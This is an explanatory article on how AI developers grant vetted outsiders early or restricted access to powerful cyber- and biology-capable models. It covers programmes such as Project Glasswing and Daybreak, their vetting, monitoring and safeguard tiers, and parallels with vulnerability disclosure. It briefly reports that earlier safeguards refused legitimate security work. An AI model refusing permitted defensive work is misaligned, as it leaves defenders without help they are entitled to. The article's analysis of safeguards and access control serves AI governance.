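# Controlled early access for third parties before general release of powerful AI models

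## What early access means and how it became common

Early access means letting selected outsiders use a powerful AI model before its general release to all paying customers or the public. These outsiders, or partners, may be security teams, government institutes, university researchers or ordinary companies. The practice goes back to at least 2019, when OpenAI shared a text-writing model with four research groups. It spread in the spring of 2026, after developers had built models that could find and attack software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people.

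A model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its weights, a file of numbers, store what it learned. Anyone with the file and strong enough computers can run the model, copy it and retrain it. With hosted access, the file stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests through a website or programming interface and get back only the answers. Safeguards are measures the developer adds to prevent harmful use. Some are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as identity checks on users, or classifiers, which are separate AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block what looks dangerous.

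### Four questions about any programme

Describing an early access programme requires knowing who gets access, what exactly they get, for what purpose, and until when. Announcements tend to be clear about who gets access but vague about the rest.

Early access can take several forms. OpenAI handled its 2019 model, GPT-2, in several ways at once. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), some partners got the model itself under a legal agreement, some got a secure interface for generating text from it, and the public got a collection of texts written by the unreleased versions but could not use those versions. Another form became important in 2026, when partners used the same hosted model as everyone else but with some safeguards switched off. The main difference between these forms is how far the developer can withdraw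 access. A developer can end hosted access in an afternoon but cannot recall a file of weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended two of them for all customers after their launch in June 2026 and later restored them.

Most confusion about early access arises because the term covers activities with three different purposes. The first is testing the model. OpenAI reported that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model, to government institutes in the United States and Britain to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. The second is preparing defences, as when a software company uses the model to find and repair flaws in its own products before attackers have a model as good. The third is commercial trial. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the payments company Stripe tried it on 50 million lines of code and reported that it finished in a day a conversion that would have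 taken a team over two months by hand.

Testing, defensive use and commercial trials have different requirements. Testing is worth the delay only if a bad result can change the release, so testers must be free to report one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral body choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it over unflattering findings. Defensive use depends much less on the partner's candour than on how fast the partner can make repairs. A commercial trial may help the developer improve the product and gives the customer an advantage over its rivals, but it gives outsiders no particular reason to accept waiting. One programme can serve several of these purposes, so a defensive label is weak evidence of why a given company was included. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic's defensive programme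 of April 2026 as partners, and all three also offered the restricted model on their cloud platforms.

### Head start or lasting tier

Early access can be temporary or lasting, and the two call for different justifications. A head start is a temporary period in which only partners have the model. The case for it depends on what they get done in that time. A trusted access tier gives vetted users abilities that stay blocked for the public, with no planned end date. The case for it depends on the vetting and on the claim that those abilities will remain too dangerous for general use. People left out of a head start get the model later, while people left out of a tier go without the blocked abilities, at least until another developer offers them.

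Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are hard to classify. On 7 April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a closed group of firms and foundations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme, gave no date for a public version, but said that models of this class would reach all users once the company had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June Anthropic judged that it had those safeguards and launched two products. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while the closed group received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

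Fable and Mythos differ in how they handle certain requests. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor), they pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. In early data from Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch, and in those sessions the two products perform in effect identically. They also cost the same. The safeguards on Mythos depend on the user, since Anthropic planned to give biologists a version with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on, the reverse of what the security firms had. The company's technical report on the September versions (Anthropic, 2026) calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model.

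The April partners had a head start in some abilities and a separate tier of access in others. For general work such as programming or financial analysis, they were ahead by nine weeks, plus several more for those who had begun before the announcement. For finding flaws in software, the gap lasted until September, when Anthropic began to let ordinary users do this too, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The gap has not closed for writing exploits, the code or procedures that use a flaw to cause harm. Fable 5.1 still diverted such requests, along with requests for penetration testing, in which a hired team attacks a client's systems to find their weak points.

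Later events suggest that access to these last abilities will stay restricted. In October Anthropic moved the members of its April programme into the highest level of a standing scheme for security professionals. The terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) allow it to narrow or withdraw access after violations, and they set no date for opening the restricted abilities to everyone. When it released the November versions, Anthropic told organisations in security and biomedicine to apply for Mythos through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Early access to exploit writing had become a standing tier of access. In a case like this, whether a model has been released has to be judged separately for each ability.

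### From GPT-2 to April 2026

GPT-2 continued a given text in fluent English, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse. The company had built the model in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November, and studied each step along the way. OpenAI called this a staged release.

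OpenAI gave four partners early access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from the model after it had been trained further on specialised material. OpenAI's standard agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could withhold approval only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Access ended automatically with the evaluation period, which makes this early access for testing, with all four questions answered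 in writing.

It is harder to say whether the delay did any good. Solaiman and colleagues found people on public forums discussing misuse but almost nobody capable of it, and took this as grounds for releasing the full model. That finding is equally consistent with caution having worked and with the danger having been small. The researchers also conceded that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing. Meanwhile, two groups of students had independently reproduced the model, and one of them published its version, so OpenAI could not control when an equivalent became available.

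Another weakness of releasing weights in stages is that every stage depends on nobody leaking the file. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form in 2022 and intended to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

By then OpenAI had already changed course. It kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own servers and let approved users reach the model through an interface, partly for commercial reasons. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named and justified this practice. It argued that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes without giving them the information. Sharing partial information does not allow the same control, because the same knowledge can serve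 good and bad purposes. A recipient knows either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published a chatbot without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The file was useless to users unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, in which case they had the complete chatbot. Recipients can also pass information on to others, and the developer cannot take it back.

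Structured access therefore needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls, which is far easier to ensure when users never hold a copy of the system. Nearly every programme of 2026 uses this design. Shevlane's chapter dealt with how to provide access, though, and much less with who should get it first.

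The differential access proposal of 2025 aims to shape who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. Developers would promote weak capabilities widely, offer stronger ones to vetted users under controls, and deny the most dangerous to all but a select few. The proposal responds to a complaint that developers had been deciding on release by listing possible harms, without asking which defenders could use the capability. Refusing everyone can also leave defenders unprepared, because attackers may steal a comparable model, build one, or wait for a free one.

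Two launches in April 2026 put something close to this into practice. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and the expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Press coverage paired the two launches, and Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* compared them with GPT-2, but only Anthropic had withheld a new general-purpose model from the public altogether. OpenAI gave partners a variant of its existing flagship, trained to refuse less security work. Because the public already had the base model, the variant was a separate access tier from the start. OpenAI repeated the pattern in May, when it put GPT-5.5-Cyber into limited preview two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5.

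### Why cyber ability made the difference

Developers had worried about misuse for years without withholding whole models. One change was the size of the jump in capability between models. When Anthropic had its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), a post by the programmer Simon Willison, reproduces these figures. Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he believed the warning, in part because people with nothing to sell were describing the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports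 had gone from obvious rubbish to real findings within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, of the widely used tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Neither man was talking about Mythos in particular, so their accounts support the general concern more than the claims about Mythos.

Cyber ability is also dual-use, and its two uses are unusually hard to tell apart. A defender and an attacker looking for the same flaw may type the same request, so a filter based only on the request will either block both or help both. The natural remedy is to check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving away from limiting what models can do and towards verifying who uses them.

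Cornell's researchers could learn a good deal about disinformation in nine months, but they could not make the public immune to it. Early access can have a more lasting effect in software security, because a maintainer who repairs a flaw removes it for everyone who installs the update. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Willison traced the repair to 25 March, two weeks before the public heard of the model. Even a few weeks of early access can therefore be useful, though Tech Brew pointed out that freely downloadable models tend to match closed ones within months.

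Companies also had commercial reasons to offer selective access. It let them earn money from models they were unwilling to sell openly, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that it gave them a say in which security firms would have the best tools. A private company that decides who may prepare for a danger, and for how long, needs better rules than its own judgement. Two older practices suggest possible rules. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later. In clinical trials, small groups take an unproven drug under close monitoring, and an independent committee reviews interim results and can advise stopping the trial before the drug reaches everyone else.

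## How current programmes admit partners and control what they do

By December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published rules for letting outsiders use their strongest security models. The rules set out roughly the same steps. The developer decides which abilities to restrict, selects partners, checks their identity, and binds them with contract terms and security requirements. It then limits what each account can do, monitors use, admits more partners over time, and ends access if it sees cause. The companies differed most in how they selected partners. Anthropic began with about 50 institutions, while OpenAI aimed at thousands of verified individuals.

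### Matching abilities to defenders

The 2025 differential access proposal is a method for deciding what to restrict and whom to admit. Developers first rate the model's cyber skill on a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. Level 0 means no skill, level 4 matches a human expert and level 6 matches a well-resourced state. The model's rating is its highest level in any area, so a model that reaches level 2 at one kind of task and level 5 at another is rated 5. The rating is a stand-in for risk, which also depends on factors that are hard to test, such as how quickly attackers and defenders would each adopt the model.

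The proposal sets out three approaches, each stricter than the last and meant for more capable models: promote access, manage access and deny by default. Promoting access can include publishing the model's weights or paying defenders to adopt it. Managing access takes more administration, because the developer must check users and give different groups different abilities. Denying by default involves continuous monitoring and is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the powers of a state. Even then, the proposal recommends finding some defenders who can use the model.

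Defenders differ in maturity (how well and how safely they could use the model) and criticality (how much harm an attack on them would do to everyone else). Keystone defenders, such as the makers of operating systems and security products, rank high on both. Low-maturity critical actors, such as water utilities and hospitals, matter a great deal but have little money or expertise for security. The last group, lower-criticality force multipliers, includes people whose own systems matter little but whose work protects others.

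Four example schemes show how the parts can be combined. The first gives many start-ups and established vendors early access and financial help to build security tools for critical infrastructure. The second lets a large number of vetted researchers write exploits under monitoring, to make open-source software safer. The third brings together a small group of keystone defenders to find and fix flaws quickly. In the fourth and most restrictive, only the model's operator, which may be a government, uses the model, and it stages realistic attacks on other organisations at their request. Project Glasswing looks much like the third scheme, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber looks much like the second.

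### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing with twelve named organisations: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic. It also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Partners were to use the model only for defence. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure the computers on their networks and run penetration tests. This work is defensive in its aim, but penetration testers need the same exploits as attackers.

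Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the partners. After the preview, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, and volunteer maintainers could apply for access to the model through a separate scheme. Partners agreed to share information with one another as far as they were able, which was a much looser requirement than the reports OpenAI had required from its GPT-2 partners every four weeks. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days.

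Anthropic monitored what partners did with Mythos Preview but did not block their requests. Blocking requests would have defeated the purpose of giving partners access, but without it, few technical barriers would have prevented a badly chosen partner from misusing the model.

The programme roughly quadrupled in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. To be admitted, an organisation had to have code that could lead to catastrophe if successfully attacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the recipients included NATO and ENISA,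 the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. This condition made particular sense for that intake because a water company, unlike a cloud company or security firm, does not specialise in computer security and can have weak passwords despite being hugely important.

### OpenAI, Google and the life sciences

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) acknowledged that safeguards against ambiguous requests had been hindering legitimate security work. Under the programme OpenAI introduced in response, individuals could verify their identity through a largely automated process and then receive fewer refusals. Teams that wanted more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only part of the programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

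When OpenAI expanded the programme in April, it made it a principle that objective criteria, such as identity checks, should determine access. It said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But it still released its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. In August, OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of its Daybreak product line, into Blue and Red tiers, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

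Google started its programmes later and offered access to institutions. In July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which governments and trusted partners would use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model, inside its code-repair tool CodeMender. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria. Google gave more detail in September, when it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) said the programme would prioritise governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and core technology platforms. It described the purpose as giving defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before criminals had similar tools.

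In April 2026, OpenAI also applied trusted access to biology when it launched GPT‑Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and related research, in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. According to eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind*, access began with business customers in the United States, subject to governance, security and oversight requirements, and the rollout included Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk. OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, made legitimate scientific research a condition of entry.

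GPT-Rosalind vets its users as the security programmes do, but their main justification does not apply to it. Biologists cannot issue an update that protects everyone from a pathogen, so a few months of early access would do much less to make general release safe than it does in security. In May, OpenAI opened a branch for vetted developers and US government partners working on pandemic preparedness, through *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This is the closest thing to a head start for defenders. For everyone else, GPT-Rosalind is a lasting trusted access tier. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the technical report on the latest version, lists trust-based access among the model's safeguards.

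OpenAI runs a separate tier for organisations that need only its general models for biology. Applicants to this tier must give OpenAI additional information about themselves and their proposed uses.

The main options in early December 2026 were as follows.

| Programme and tier | Who can join | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real |
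| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Exploit development and authorised penetration testing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus specialised cyber models |
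| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and other approved partners | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations and US academic laboratories | A specialised life sciences model |

### Identity checks, contracts and security requirements

To verify identity, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. It is harder for applicants to prove that they do security work, and the requirements rise with the tier. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a redacted report,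 contract or client reference.

Companies can refuse applicants for reasons unrelated to competence. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and whether the organisation might pass on the model's abilities. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every new application for Specialized Access together with the US government. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Both companies also keep approval separate from payment. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says the same about buying a subscription.

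Time spent reviewing applications shortens the head start that early access is supposed to provide. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access.

The central contract term in all three companies' security programmes governs whose systems a partner may work on and who may use the model. Anthropic's standard approval covers a partner's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent research for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reported flaws). A partner that wants to serve clients needs further approval for each service. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic will remove a partner that serves customers without approval. OpenAI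 forbids partners to resell Daybreak or build it into customers' products, and refers firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program bars partners from sharing or selling access, and only their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the model.

Under these clauses, few people beyond those the developer has vetted can instruct the model. The clauses also exclude much of the market, since many organisations buy their security from outside firms.

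Security requirements address a different risk, the theft of an honest partner's account. Anthropic's lowest tier requires a second proof of identity at sign-in and new API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a long password that lets a program use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model too. From 15 December 2026, the tier prohibits long-lived keys and requires sign-in methods that a fake website cannot capture. Red Team Access adds background checks on staff, devices under the organisation's control and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds a single managed sign-in and malware protection on every device.

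OpenAI has made a similar change for individuals, who need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present. Existing members who do not comply by 1 October 2026 will lose access.

Much of this depends on trust. Anthropic can use its console to check the age of an API key or count users, but organisations only attest to controls such as background checks. An applicant's confirmation that someone has authorised each test is also hard to verify from outside. A careless partner could therefore be admitted and then not follow the controls in practice.

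### Technical limits and monitoring

After approval, the developer adjusts the safeguards on the partner's account. Anthropic's security tiers change only its cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester gets no additional help with biology. Every tier still prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and damage to the physical world. OpenAI said approved defenders could analyse malware and validate patches, among other uses, while its safeguards continued to block credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

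Other limits apply within the partner organisation. An administrator must assign access to particular people or projects. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 25 or 75 users, Anthropic suspends cyber privileges in all of the organisation's workspaces until the number falls. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and users must turn it on for each request that needs it. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval on top of Daybreak Red, and organisations that want it must also register the network addresses they will connect from.

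Monitoring requires the developer to see what partners ask and how the model responds. Many companies normally avoid this by negotiating zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their requests. Anthropic requires data retention by default to detect misuse, and wants people as well as software to review suspicious activity. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not support that human review, so most customers there cannot join. In April OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting its permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using them and why.

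Organisations that already hold an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the cyber tiers for internal work without having their data stored. Anthropic also plans a system that would keep the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer. OpenAI requires a special form of safety processing when a GPT-6 Cyber project retains no data. Companies have good reasons to keep lists of their own unrepaired flaws private, but each exemption makes the developer more dependent on the partner's own supervision. Google explicitly requires this supervision from Fairwind partners, who must track their employees' access and use.

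### Widening and ending access

Programmes have widened by admitting more partners, admitting new kinds of partner, and giving people a model's results without access to the model. OpenAI did the first two with GPT-Rosalind. It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, and in October its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to academic laboratories.

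Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced the results-only approach in August. Its premise is that the greatest danger comes from a user who can steer the model. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they owned and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, which a person had to approve. Anthropic also began working with security companies to run Mythos 5 behind their existing products. A customer of such a product might receive a patch but could not ask for an exploit. This approach reaches far more organisations than vetting each one would. However, a list of flaws in one's own code is still sensitive, and the approach does not help researchers whose work consists of questioning the model.

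Developers have also funded wider access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Free access alone would do little for an organisation with nobody to act on the findings, so training and support may matter as much as the model.

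The published terms are less generous about how access ends. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access after a violation at its sole discretion. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days. Individuals in OpenAI's programme can lose approval if they switch off a security setting, and switching it back on does not restore approval. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected individuals and invited them to reapply with no guarantee of success. A system built on objective criteria has a serious weakness if someone can lose access this way while investigating a flaw.

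Partners can also lose access for reasons outside the programme. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export control directive. The end of Glasswing was less disruptive, because its members moved into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

### A browser maker, a small hospital and a lone researcher

Suppose a developer has a model like Mythos Preview and three applicants for access. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview's skill would put it at level 4 or above on the proposal's scale, which rules out promoting access to everyone.

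The large browser maker is a keystone defender, with a security team capable of using the model and repairs that reach a very large number of people. The proposal would give it the full model, including exploit writing, with minimal safeguards, because a working exploit shows which of a thousand reported flaws need attention first. Under Anthropic's December terms, the browser maker's in-house attack team could seek Red Team Access by naming its leader and documenting its security programme. The company's other developers would get Defense Access. Specialized Access would probably be closed to the company unless it had come through Glasswing, since that tier is for testing things like flight systems and interbank transfers.

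The small hospital is critical but has low maturity. It mostly runs other companies' software, so it could not repair many of the flaws it found, and an attacker who stole its login would gain a dangerous tool. It should benefit from the model without operating it. Its software suppliers could use the model to fix their products, and a security vendor could run the model in the background and send the hospital alerts. The operator of a more dangerous model could test the hospital's defences. The hospital could also apply directly, since Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most infrastructure operators and Google counts health care among its priorities. Fairwind's rule that only internal security teams may use the model would be hard for a hospital without such a team to meet.

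A lone researcher has no important systems to protect but may find flaws in software that millions use. Vetting is difficult because no employer supervises the work or answers for it. The proposal's sample tiers give such a person partial access, enough to write a small exploit proving that a flaw is real but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a chosen target. Anthropic's Defense Access lets individuals validate flaws, but only organisations can join the tier that allows exploit development. OpenAI's Blue tier also admits individuals, who get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but ordinary safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

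The programmes treat the browser maker and the hospital much as the proposal recommends, but they are stricter with the researcher. The proposal's scheme for independent researchers included large-scale exploit generation, but no company offers individuals a standard route to that on its newest models.

### Few institutions or many individuals

The strongest argument for starting with institutions is that one repair by an operating system maker can protect more people than thousands of separate users could by examining their own machines. A developer can also study 50 applicants closely, talk to their security staff and hold a company responsible under contract. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the developer has fewer accounts to close.

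A programme that admits fewer organisations can still reach many people. If each of the roughly 200 Glasswing members filled the 25 places that Specialized Access allows, 5,000 people could use the model, which is comparable with the "thousands" of individuals in OpenAI's April plan. Large members also have contractors and suppliers, and outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview even though it had few partners. The institutional approach also hurts competition, because large firms that a developer already knows start with an advantage. Axios observed that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now compete on access to models too.

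Admitting individuals brings in people an institutional list tends to miss, such as the volunteer who maintains a small but essential piece of open-source software. It spreads the search for flaws over a much wider range of code, and published criteria make it harder for a developer to favour its friends. But checking someone's identity reveals little about their intentions. It deters people who fear being traced, but does less to stop someone with a clean record and bad plans, or a criminal who has bought someone else's verified account, which is why the physical security key matters. Automated checks also repeat any mistake across every account they handle, as OpenAI found.

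How serious these risks are depends on what the model is helping with. Helping a stranger analyse malware carries a modest risk, and thousands of extra analysts could bring a large benefit. Helping a stranger write exploits for unpatched software is much riskier, because a single bad actor could do widespread harm before anyone noticed. On that reasoning, a developer should let verified individuals use the model for analysis and flaw-checking, but limit exploit writing to organisations that can supervise their staff.

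Anthropic and OpenAI have largely converged on whom to admit, from opposite directions. Anthropic, which started with institutions, let individuals apply for Defense Access to its Mythos models in October. OpenAI, which objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, now reserves Daybreak Red for organisations, with a few exceptions. The companies still disagree about which lone researchers should get access. The most useful evidence would be how often verified individuals misuse their access compared with employees of approved organisations, which the developers' own records could show.

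## Vulnerability disclosure as a template

Identity checks and contracts determine who may use a restricted model, but they give the public no reason to wait for access and set no end date. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure provides both for a single software flaw, which stays secret while someone writes a fix and becomes public on a date that everyone involved knows in advance. Developers and policy writers have borrowed the idea for AI models, sometimes with its usual 90-day deadline, but it suits the flaws that a model finds much better than the release of the model itself.

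### From private report to public update

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image lets an attacker take over any phone with a certain photo app. She privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the app. The vendor confirms the problem, ranks it against its other reports, and writes and tests a fix. She and the vendor then publicly describe the flaw, and users install the update. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sometimes acts as a coordinator, for instance when several vendors must respond together.

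Everyone who knows about a vulnerability before publication is under an embargo and must keep it secret. If the flaw affects one vendor, this involves only the finder and the vendor. When many products contain the flawed component, their vendors must also agree to release fixes on the same day, because attackers can use the first fix to help find the flaw in the other products.

Early computer security had no such rules. According to Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, some researchers published flaws immediately, some vendors denied the flaws existed, and companies often treated people who reported flaws as attackers. CERT/CC dates from the late 1980s, and international standards came later. Many companies still have no clear way to receive a report. In 2026, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*,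 two US security agencies advised companies to promise not to use hacking laws against good-faith researchers and to state their embargo periods in advance.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, made the 90-day deadline for fixing flaws common. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details so that users can update. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that since July 2025 the team has also announced, within a week of notifying a vendor, which product is affected and when the deadline falls, without describing the flaw.

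### Why secrecy needs a deadline

A vendor that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to patch it quickly. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that chooses when to release its patch and a planner, acting for the public, that chooses how long the flaw stays secret. Patching fast costs the vendor more than patching slowly. Attacks cost users money, but the vendor bears only part of that loss, through angry customers and a damaged reputation.

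In simplified form, the vendor picks its patch date *t* to make this sum as small as possible:

*C*(*t*) + *λL*(*t*, *T*)

*C* is the cost of developing the patch, which falls as the vendor takes longer. *L* is the loss to users, which grows with every day they go without a patch, and grows faster after the publication date, *T*. The planner wants to minimize *C* + *L*. The vendor bears only a share of the users' loss, *λ*, which is between zero and one, so it typically patches later than the planner would like.

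An example with invented numbers shows how a deadline helps. Suppose each extra week saves the vendor $5,000, attacks cost users $10,000 a week while the flaw is secret, and the vendor bears losses equal to a fifth of that. Waiting costs the vendor only $2,000 a week, so it waits, even though users lose twice what it saves. Once the flaw is published at the deadline, attacks cost users $40,000 a week and the vendor $8,000. Waiting would then cost the vendor more than it saves, so it will try to finish by the deadline.

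The planner can shorten the disclosure period only so far, because patching costs the vendor more the faster it has to work. If the vendor had only three days, meeting the deadline might cost it more than missing it, and users would face the worst attacks without a patch. Within those limits, the planner does best by shortening the period until the vendor speeds up. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period does not always produce a better patch.

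### Meltdown and Spectre

Processors save time by guessing what a program will need next and doing the work early. Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers found in 2017, let a malicious program exploit that guesswork to read protected data, including passwords. The flaws affected chips from several makers, and fixing them required work from chip makers, cloud companies, computer manufacturers and operating system developers.

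Project Zero told Intel about the vulnerabilities in June 2017, according to Intel's (2018) letter to Congress. The 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired by the end of September, but Project Zero extended it to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies working on fixes. A core group developed the fixes first. Intel then briefed a wider circle of computer makers and cloud providers, gave them only the information they needed to install the fixes, and had them agree to keep it confidential until 9 January.

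The Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities were announced on 3 January, six days before the agreed date. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* attributes the early announcement to a leak, and the security firm Flashpoint recalls that Google published considerable detail ahead of schedule. The main purpose of the embargo was to allow time for fixes, and many were ready by then. Firms that had not been told in advance fared worse. SecurityWeek reported that the news caught the cloud company Digital Ocean off guard and that the company complained about the embargo.

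None of the companies had warned CERT/CC or US-CERT, the US government's emergency response team, so both learned of the flaws when everyone else did. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January. The lack of warning looked worse because of earlier reports, mentioned in Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*, that Intel had told Chinese companies before it told the US government.

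Intel argued in its defence that telling more people would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely. This is a good reason for not telling people who could not help write the fixes, but a weaker one for not telling companies like Digital Ocean, which had customers to protect and no time to prepare. Still, a group of rival companies kept a very valuable secret for more than six months, and it leaked only in the last week.

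### From one flaw to a whole model

Temporary secrecy about a flaw makes sense if six things are true:

1. The secret is a specific fact.
2. Someone identifiable can fix it.
3. Attackers are unlikely to find it soon.
4. The fix reaches users before an exploit does.
5. Few people need to know.
6. Secrecy ends on a date.

All six more or less held for Meltdown and Spectre. They hold less well for a whole model.

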